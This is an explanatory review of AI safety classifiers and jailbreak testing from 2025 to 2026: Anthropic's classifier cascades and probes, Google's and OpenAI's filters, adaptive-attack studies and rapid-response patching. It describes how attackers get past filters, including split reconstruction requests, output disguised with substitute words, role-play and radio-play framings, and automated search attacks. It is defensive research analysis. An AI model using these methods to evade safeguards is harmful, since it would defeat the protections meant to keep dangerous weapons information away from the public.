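For the automated evaluation, the team trained smaller classifiers on the chemical weapons rules alone and chose thresholds that blocked far fewer harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the jailbreak prompts without classifiers and to 4.4% with them. A jailbreak counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, a lower bar than in the bounty. The prompts included 5,681 that used techniques the team had kept out of the training data, and some that it had designed to get past classifiers.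 Because the test used a fixed set of prompts, the 4.4% does not estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Classifying the text increased compute use by 23.7%. The average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of the work was reading users' input. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. When the team applied the improved method to rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

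The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with chemical weapons as the subject. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four entrants got through all eight questions, and one of them did so with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another attack was a borderline case, because it needed parts of the last answer fed to it. The winning methods included codes, role-play and the replacement of alarming words with innocent ones. (A later summary by Anthropic places the universal jailbreak in a "bug bounty", which makes it sound as if the prototype had been broken.)

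Anthropic points out that the contest favoured attackers in two ways. Entrants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could discover only by trying the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have studied the attacks and retrained. But the prizes were small, $10,000 and $20,000, and entrants had only a week, while someone with a serious purpose might have months.

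### Split requests and disguised answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. One is the reconstruction attack, a mosaic prompt contained in a single message. The user breaks a harmful request into pieces that look harmless, scatters them through a longer text and has the model put them back together. The input classifier doesn't block the message because the pieces look harmless.

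In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive words with agreed substitutes. Someone who has read the request can understand the answer, but the output classifier does not receive the request. The impossibility proof by Glukhov and colleagues relied on the same limitation.

Attackers can combine the two, hiding the question from one classifier and the answer from the other.

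### What a disguise costs the attacker

When a jailbreak disguises a question by splitting it into fragments and requiring an answer in an artificial form, the model answers less accurately. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

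The drop in scores understates the loss of knowledge, because each question has four options and guessing alone scores 25%. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 74.2% means it knows about 66% of the answers, a score of 49% means it knows about 32%, and a score of 32.3% means it knows about 10%. The attack that lowered the score to 32.3% got past the classifiers by destroying most of the knowledge an attacker would want from the model.

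This hurts a novice most. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again, but then an expert needs the model less. A novice may follow a wrong instruction and find out weeks later, or never, why the result failed. Errors also multiply over a long task. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a process in which every step has to succeed. It assumes that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail, and that a jailbreaker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half for the rest, as the best bounty participant roughly did. The chance per step is then

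0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, with an unguarded model and 0.77^50, or about two in a million, with the jailbroken one. Sharma and colleagues don't offer this as a forecast. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and people recover from mistakes by asking follow-up questions.

Defenders can't rely on the loss in answer quality that comes from disguising a request. This loss differed by 17 points between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues infer that attackers can probably find disguises that spoil less of the answer. A more capable model can also lose more quality and still be useful. But even a filter that fails to block an attack has some value if it drives attackers towards disguises that make the answers worse. Anthropic's tests therefore measure how much of the unguarded model's answer an attacker recovers,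 not just whether the model replied.

### Reading both sides together

Both attacks work by hiding the connection between a request and its answer from the two classifiers. The January 2026 redesign replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then checks the answer together with the request, a batch of tokens at a time. Substitute words that look innocent in the answer look much less innocent beside the instruction to use them. A split request also becomes easier to recognise once the model starts putting the pieces together. The existing input classifier did well without special training when the team gave it the whole exchange.

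Red-teamers attacked both designs. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight target questions. The red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against Anthropic's updated version of the old design, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and, by the red-teamers' own account, took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two against the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and took 100 hours to find.

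It also needed 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Very few exchanges need an expensive check, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. In a cascade of this kind, the average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first classifier, c2 is the cost of the second, and f is the share of exchanges that the first one escalates. Anthropic's first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c2 to 1 gives

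1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The first stage doesn't have to be very accurate, because a false alarm there uses only a little extra compute and the user never notices it. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as the exchange classifier.

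The first stage accounts for 77% of the total compute (0.33 of 0.43), so a first stage that needed almost none would save most of it. Escalating half as many exchanges would save only 0.05.

### Linear probes

A probe can be that first stage. While a language model works on a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. These normally go to waste once the model has chosen the next word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

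p(harmful) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n + b)

Here a₁ to a_n are the activations at the current token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The last layer of the text classifiers that Kezins and colleagues tried to certify uses the same formula, but a probe's inputs are numbers the guarded model has already computed from the text. For a model the size of Google's open Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

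A probe that scores every token is prone to false alarms, because a single odd word can make the score spike. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so a high score has to persist before the system responds.

They also changed how the probe learns from its mistakes. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 on that paragraph, since it belongs to a harmful answer half the time. The team instead weighted each position by the probe's own averaged score z there:

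weight = e^z / (sum of e^z over all positions)

If three positions have scores of −2, 0 and 3, they get weights of 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. In a harmful answer, training therefore concentrates on the part where the probe detects harm and gives little weight to the harmless opening. In a harmless answer, a single high-scoring false alarm takes nearly all the weight and is strongly corrected, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to cut off a user's answer. Leaving out either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse at catching attacks.

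The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one, while adding practically no computation. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a reason not to use it alone to block anything.

The probe and the classifier together did much better than either alone. To check how independent their errors were, the team compared how they ranked the jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings agreed less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all were trained on similar data. The probe apparently detects something in the model's activations that classifiers miss when they process only the text.

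In the final system, a probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −3, the combined score is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. The classifier can therefore outweigh a high probe score, but it can't catch an attack that the probe misses, because that exchange is never passed to it.

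### Results of the redesign

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers judge exchanges without blocking any. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have blocked 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated. With c1 close to zero and f at 0.055, the compute formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction in compute.

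Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to compute if it guarded Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more compute to run.

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
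| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a great deal of compute, but it reduces refusals less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but the baseline is the 0.38-point figure from the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations, which might have been partly chance. Anthropic's updated version of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

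Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison with the old design. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. The conditions had also changed, because the later programmes replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid extra for more detailed answers, which should have made the attacks stronger.

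A bounty also tests classifiers only against the people who enter it. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore best understood as a rough lower limit on the work that people like these participants would need to find one. Attacks on the deployed classifiers continued after the paper came out.

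### Google's probes

Google was working on the same idea. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask very similar questions. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given written instructions for the task, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

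Google's cascade uses two thresholds where Anthropic's uses one:

- score at or below the lower threshold: allow
- score between the two: ask the language model
- score at or above the upper threshold: block

The probe can therefore block a request on its own when it is very confident, which Anthropic's cannot. This saves compute but exposes users directly to the probe's worst mistakes. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything made fewer errors than Flash alone, by a measure that penalised false alarms on harmless traffic most heavily. The uncertainty in these comparisons is wide. The study covers only requests, while Anthropic's probe keeps checking as the model answers.

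Long requests caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage barely changes the score of a long document. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a message of 20 tokens the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a message of 10,000 tokens the average is about −0.99, and the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by replacing the overall average with either the highest single score or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training on long requests instead gave similar results but took more than ten times as much compute.

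Google put probes based on this work into Gemini, and its newer models combine them with other safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the safeguards that act while the model is running. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises them as several kinds of classifiers, probes, fixed text patterns, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* groups them into three layers. The first checks the request and the conversation so far, the second uses internal detectors to catch requests that only look harmless, and the third follows the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation. thezvi complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security that followed in late October, builds on the same framework, according to Help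 Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026).

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a component that takes the same approach to protecting agents. It checks an agent's proposed commands first with quick fixed rules and then with a language model.

### OpenAI's topic filter

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade is a fast classifier that checks only the subject, as it already did in the company's 2025 models. Anthropic's first-stage probe is instead meant to detect signs of harm.

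A small classifier can reliably recognise a request's subject when people write plainly, because this is easier than recognising bad intentions. But it then sends every microbiology student's questions to the second stage. If 8% of a service's traffic concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the second stage reads at least that share (f ≥ 0.08), even if all the users are innocent. The classifier may also fail to recognise a chemistry request in disguised wording, and then the second stage never reads it. OpenAI's probes catch some of these requests because they don't depend on the wording in the same way.

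OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open models that read an operator's policy together with the text to be judged. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, is used to train the classifier, which doesn't see it afterward. With OpenAI's approach, an operator can change a rule and have it apply to the next message, but the model must read the policy every time. OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting a verdict as correct only if it was right under all of them.

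### Whether probes are harder to fool

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker can influence what a model writes much more easily than what happens inside it. This is plausible, since a model must in some sense interpret a disguised question before it can answer. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic tested the probe alone only on stored jailbreaks that nobody had designed to fool it, and its human red-teamers attacked the probe and the classifier as one system. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes against attacks that adapted to them, and concluded that their techniques did not significantly reduce the attacks' success rate.

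## Testing filters against attackers who adapt, 2025 to 2026

Google tested its probes with attacks that adapted to them, which few other developers of defences had done. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran such attacks against twelve defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore not strong evidence that a defence is secure.

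### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues attacked eight of the defences with the search program that had beaten MELON. They attacked the other four with reinforcement learning, which also works by trial and revision but retrains the attack-writing model on the scores its attempts receive. The competition in which people attacked MELON covered the same eight defences as the search program. It had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

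Two of the twelve defences add something to the prompt. Spotlighting puts marks around the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any material that might contain an injection. On one model, a standard fixed attack succeeded against them 1% and 4% of the time, while the search program succeeded 99% of the time against both. The search program succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini, at 47% and 69%, but that model was also the hardest to attack without any defence. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every test request. Its designers had trained it on attacks generated in advance, a method that image researchers had found inadequate years before.

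Four of the twelve were stand-alone filters. The team put each in front of agents doing simulated office work and measured how often the agents followed hidden instructions.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
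| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped only one attack in ten. An operator would have to make either filter less strict before using it, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the small signs of robustness would remain after that change.

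The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so a developer who tested only that attack on that model would have reported a perfect score for any filter.

The search program received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could measure whether a failed attempt had come closer to getting past the filter. People attacking a filter that runs on a company's servers often can't see this score.

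The results also don't apply directly to the filters on the largest companies' models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve defences tested. Three of the four filters were small models derived from BERT, and ten of the twelve defences were designed against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The study discredits a way of testing defences, but it doesn't show how well a much larger classifier, trained on far more varied attacks, would withstand the same effort.

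### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the search program with the human competitors on 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. A developer who relied on the program alone would therefore have judged about nine scenarios safe that a competitor broke.

The comparison somewhat favoured the human attackers, because the program ran once per scenario while up to 500 people could try, and one success among them was enough. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the program beat the other two, so it performed about as well as a good individual. Nasr and colleagues expect it would do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied so much between runs.

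The competition also showed that success rates per attempt can be misleading. For one pair of tasks, participants attacked six models with and without Prompt Guard 2. On five of the six, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without. A filter that can only block things hardly helps an attacker, so the difference must come from chance or from who took part and how practised they were. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who repeatedly send the same text may account for most submissions in an open contest.

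The same doubt applies to the rates per 100,000 attempts that Anthropic published for its successive classifier designs. These rates fall if the defence improves, but also if the attackers are less skilled or more of them waste their attempts.

### Errors in the scoring

Testers usually have another language model judge whether attacks succeeded, because there are thousands of answers to check, but that model also makes mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attack program learned to repeat a phrase many times because this raised its score, but the trick revealed nothing useful about the defence. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

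Tehabsim and colleagues found a much larger error. They reread 40 answers that the automatic grader of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, had marked as harmful. Only three met a stricter standard, which required something a person could act on. At that ratio, a reported success rate of 80% would fall to 6%. Forty answers from one set of tests can't establish the ratio for others, but they are a good reason to check who or what did the grading behind any published rate.

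Even an accurate count of refusals can give a filter too much credit, because the model behind it refuses some requests by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When a filter blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message, so a tester can count those messages and attribute the remaining refusals to the model:

filter's share = filter's blocks / (filter's blocks + model's own refusals)

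Testers put WildGuard in front of two open models and sent 100 disguised harmful requests in each test. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. WildGuard reads only text, so it blocked nothing when the harmful text arrived inside an image. When the testers showed WildGuard the original request but sent the model the disguised one, WildGuard blocked 98 out of 100, which was 99% of the requests stopped.

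A filter in a real product receives only the disguised request. Zhang and colleagues found that the published test code for one defence automatically gives the defence the undisguised request, and that four other published test programs have the same flaw in their design. A researcher who reuses such code unchanged will therefore unknowingly overstate how well a defence works. After the team corrected the error, the largest measured benefit of the first defence fell from 63 percentage points to 3.

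A system whose filter blocks nothing can still be safe, since the model may refuse everything anyway. To find out what a filter adds, a tester therefore has to run the same attack without it. On one model, a text-only filter and a filter that also reads images looked about equally good against requests in images, with 91 and 100 refusals out of 100, although the text-only filter had blocked none of them. The difference was clear on Pixtral, a more compliant model, which gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests with no filter, about the same share with either of two text-only filters, and 2% with the filter that reads images.

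Tehabsim and colleagues also counted how often a high AUROC coincides with poor detection at the threshold in use. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, in 11 of 16 combinations of a detector and a language model, the detector caught under 20% of at least one sizeable family of jailbreaks despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family.

Random choices in the set-up can also make a detector look better than it is. MTK compares each prompt with a randomly chosen bank of examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues reran its evaluation with about 50 different random choices. The choice that MTK's developers had released gave the best average AUROC on three of the four language models and the second best on the fourth. The team doesn't speculate about why. On Mistral, detection of one family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random choice. Developers can avoid the problem by reporting the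 spread of results over many random choices.

### Hours of work

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much effort the attacker needed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored effort because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Companies that aim only to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find need to measure that effort.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, measures how long it takes to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of its staff, illustrates the progress with two models released six months apart. The institute's team found a universal jailbreak for the older model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to find one for the newer model.

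Davies calls this a pretty rough metric. Suppose that a team has the same chance of success in every minute it works. If two models were equally hard to break, the second would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 43, by luck alone. The newer model is therefore very probably harder to break, but with only one measurement for each model, a 90% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 2 to 800.

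The hours needed to break a filter also depend on the attackers' skill, so they can't be compared directly across teams. The seven hours don't include the two years the team had already spent learning to jailbreak models, and a less experienced team might have needed weeks. As attackers improve, a defence must be stronger to last the same seven hours.

The averages also hide large differences between types of request and between companies. On one model, a universal jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours to find, and one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Across models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust in a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. A model's score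 on a science test accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). By December 2025, the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried.

### Dollars per jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well models resist jailbreaks without the result depending on the attacker's skill. Their report *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, compares models by how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak with the same set of tools.

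The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them. The software drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The test set contained 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a few requests, then ran only the attacks that did well on the full set.

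An answer counted only if automatic graders found it helpful and relevant. It also had to contain at least half of the harmful content on a checklist that the team had compiled from a jailbroken open model's answers.

| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
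| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits because the search never succeeded. Testing also found no universal jailbreaks for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack developed for $58 extracted harmful information from Grok in every area tested. The technical report doesn't support this. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in any one area. Most of the universal jailbreaks found randomly worked in only one area, and the expert's attacks produced none in biology on Grok 4.5.

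The team uses the same tools each time, so it can compare successive models fairly. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks in biology that the expert found on Grok 4.3, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four areas, so a newer version needs its own test. The July figures don't apply to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI and Google have released since then.

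The dollar figures are costs for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and uses it without any judgement. They exclude the cost of building the software and are not market prices for jailbreaks. They are most useful for ranking models, and Timm and colleagues report that other ways of calculating the cost change the amounts but not the order.

FAR.AI presents the test as part of a minimum standard. The techniques are widely known and other developers' products already withstand them, so a company whose model fails could have prevented the failure with published methods. The result is damaging for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since someone whom Claude refuses can try another chatbot. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a model's safeguards than failing it.

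### What no successes can show

The arithmetic of repeated attempts also works in reverse. When n independent attacks have all failed, the highest chance of success p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound, is the one that would produce so many failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. Across more than 100 million combinations, that rate would still mean at least 300,000 working universal jailbreaks.

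The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. A tester who tried just 100 random attacks on that model would have had about a one-in-six chance of finding no universal ones, and would then have reported an upper bound of 3%. That bound would have been correct for random attacks, but the rate for the expert's attacks was about 15 times higher.

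Random testing is still useful for finding where a model is weak. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five areas, random and expert attacks produced almost the same ranking of weak spots. The expert had mostly got better at exploiting the same weaknesses by concentrating on a few effective techniques.

The formula does not apply to attackers who learn from each failure, because their attempts are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed collection. For example, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's cascade with a probe included many variations on the same ideas, so they amount to far fewer than 198,000 independent tests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test cannot prove a defence secure, and that testers should try as hard as they can to break it.

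FAR.AI probably also missed some successes because of grading errors. Its team labelled 600 results by hand and found that the graders had reported success for 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the graders missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark. In biology, where they missed 33%, even an attack that always worked would score 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't be spread this evenly, because ten jailbreaks in biology counted as universal on Grok 4.3, but the counts in the table are more likely too low than too high.

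The most important omission by Timm and colleagues was attacks that adjust to the target's responses. They left out all such attacks to keep costs down, although they note that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. One example they name is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026.

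Skilled people have likewise succeeded where FAR.AI's collection failed. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder, while FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 produced none. (OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's test, so the two teams may have faced somewhat different systems.)

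Much the same happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. These appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. In OpenAI's own measurements, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of a set of difficult cybersecurity cases, compared with 94.8% in biology. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

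OpenAI had searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. At $1 an hour, this would cost about fifty times FAR.AI's $14,000. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best attack from this search, against 83.6% without the attack. The disguise therefore barely reduced the quality of the model's work, unlike the ones that Anthropic had measured on Claude Opus 4. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the attack. After further changes to the safeguards it solved none, though that result covers only an attack that OpenAI had already studied and fixed.

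On 3 August 2026, five days after FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so the organisation that produced the clean result also acknowledges the jailbreak. The article gives no details, and the jailbreak may be one the institute had already found.

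The institute's figure in hours and FAR.AI's figure in dollars are for attackers with very different access. FAR.AI sent its attacks through the interface that any paying developer can use. The institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker without this information would probably need more than a few hours to break GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI does not estimate how much longer.

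## Updating a filter after deployment, 2024 to 2026

Skilled testers keep finding universal jailbreaks within hours or days, so the harm a jailbreak does depends largely on how long it works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies put less effort into building an unbeatable filter and more into repairing the filter as soon as someone beats it. They tested how much a filter can learn from a single example of each new attack.

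A single example is too little to train on, so the researchers had a language model summarise the jailbreak technique and then write imitations containing different harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of attack. They retrained Llama Guard 2, an open filter from Meta, on these imitations and on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. They then set the filter's threshold so that it refused harmless prompts about as often as before.

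Peng and colleagues tried this on six kinds of attack and three language models. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attempts of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as a cipher attack that switched to another cipher. If half of all attempts worked before the update, at most one in 480 of the same kinds and one in 30 of the altered versions would work afterwards. Twenty different altered attempts could then still have an even chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues also fixed the altered versions in advance, and an attacker who could test variations on the updated filter would probably do better.

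Much of the gain came from the imitations. When the team trained only on copies of the one example, 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it used all the imitations. Retraining also worked better than a repair that takes fewer resources, in which a language model writes text patterns for the system to block. The patterns stopped most repeats of a known attack but did much worse on altered versions.

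Peng and colleagues point out that a quick repair helps only if the company notices the jailbreak and serious harm takes many exchanges. A repair would come too late to prevent a disaster that takes only one answer to cause.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its chemistry filter blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. An outside researcher reports that the filter misses dangerous questions when the user presents them as scenes in a radio play. This example and its numbers are invented, but the update routine combines steps that Anthropic, Sangfor and academic teams describe.

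| Step | What the company measures | Rule for stopping or moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Harmful answers among reports and flagged exchanges | Open a case when a person confirms one |
| Reproduce | Share of 60 test questions on which the technique works | Close the case if it works on none |
| Judge | Detail of the answers, range of questions, how public the technique is | Set a deadline, here five days |
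| Generate variants | Detection of variants kept out of training | Stop when 500 more examples bring no improvement |
| Retrain | The same, with the threshold set for 0.05% false positives | Stop at 95% |
| Retest | Detection of each earlier attack; blocks on harmless text | Reject if any earlier attack loses over 2 points, or if blocks exceed 60 per 100,000 exchanges overall or 2% of harmless requests like the attack |
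| Release in stages | Blocks per 100,000 exchanges | Go from 1% of traffic to 10% and then 100% after a day each with no more than 71 |
| Watch | Successful uses of the technique; complaints | End the special watch after 30 days without a success |
| Roll back | Blocks per 100,000 exchanges | Restore the old version above 100 |

An engineer tries the radio play on the 60 questions, and it works on 39. If it had failed on all 60, its true success rate on such questions would very probably be under 5%.

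*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of check. Its program takes a conversation in which the model gave a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the question, and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the program reports a universal jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, more than a trained detector missed. But it found some machine-made attacks that the detector missed, because it tests what a jailbreak does rather than what it looks like.

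The radio-play jailbreak gets answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's, but the technique isn't public yet. Both facts affect how urgent the repair is. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists these factors among those that determine the company's response, along with the resources a repair needs and its effect on legitimate users. According to the report, adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence and take weeks to months. Until the repair is ready, a company can widen the safety margin, which Anthropic describes as adjustable, and accept more false positives.

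The invented company has a language model write 1,000 harmful radio plays and retrains the filter on them. The new version catches 480 of 500 harmful plays it hasn't seen, and no earlier attack works noticeably better than before. Blocks on ordinary traffic rise only from 50 to 58 per 100,000 exchanges, which is within the limit. But the new version also blocks 90 of 500 harmless requests for help with a script, up from two. Anyone who writes for radio would notice an 18% block rate at once, but it hardly changes the overall figure because such requests make up about 45 of every 100,000 exchanges.

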